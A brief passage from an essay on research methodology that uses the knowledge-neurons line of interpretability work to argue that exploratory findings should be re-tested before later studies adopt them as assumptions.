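The exemption also has to end when others build on the result. Dai and colleagues called their studies preliminary and their editing experiments a proof of concept. Three years later, *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) assumed that the neurons responsible for a fact stay the same across contexts, and used their activity to measure whether a model had recalled the fact. Chen and colleagues had reported a few months earlier that this assumption fails for most facts in LLaMA models. Researchers who adopt an exploratory finding as an assumption should first test it on their own model and prompts.
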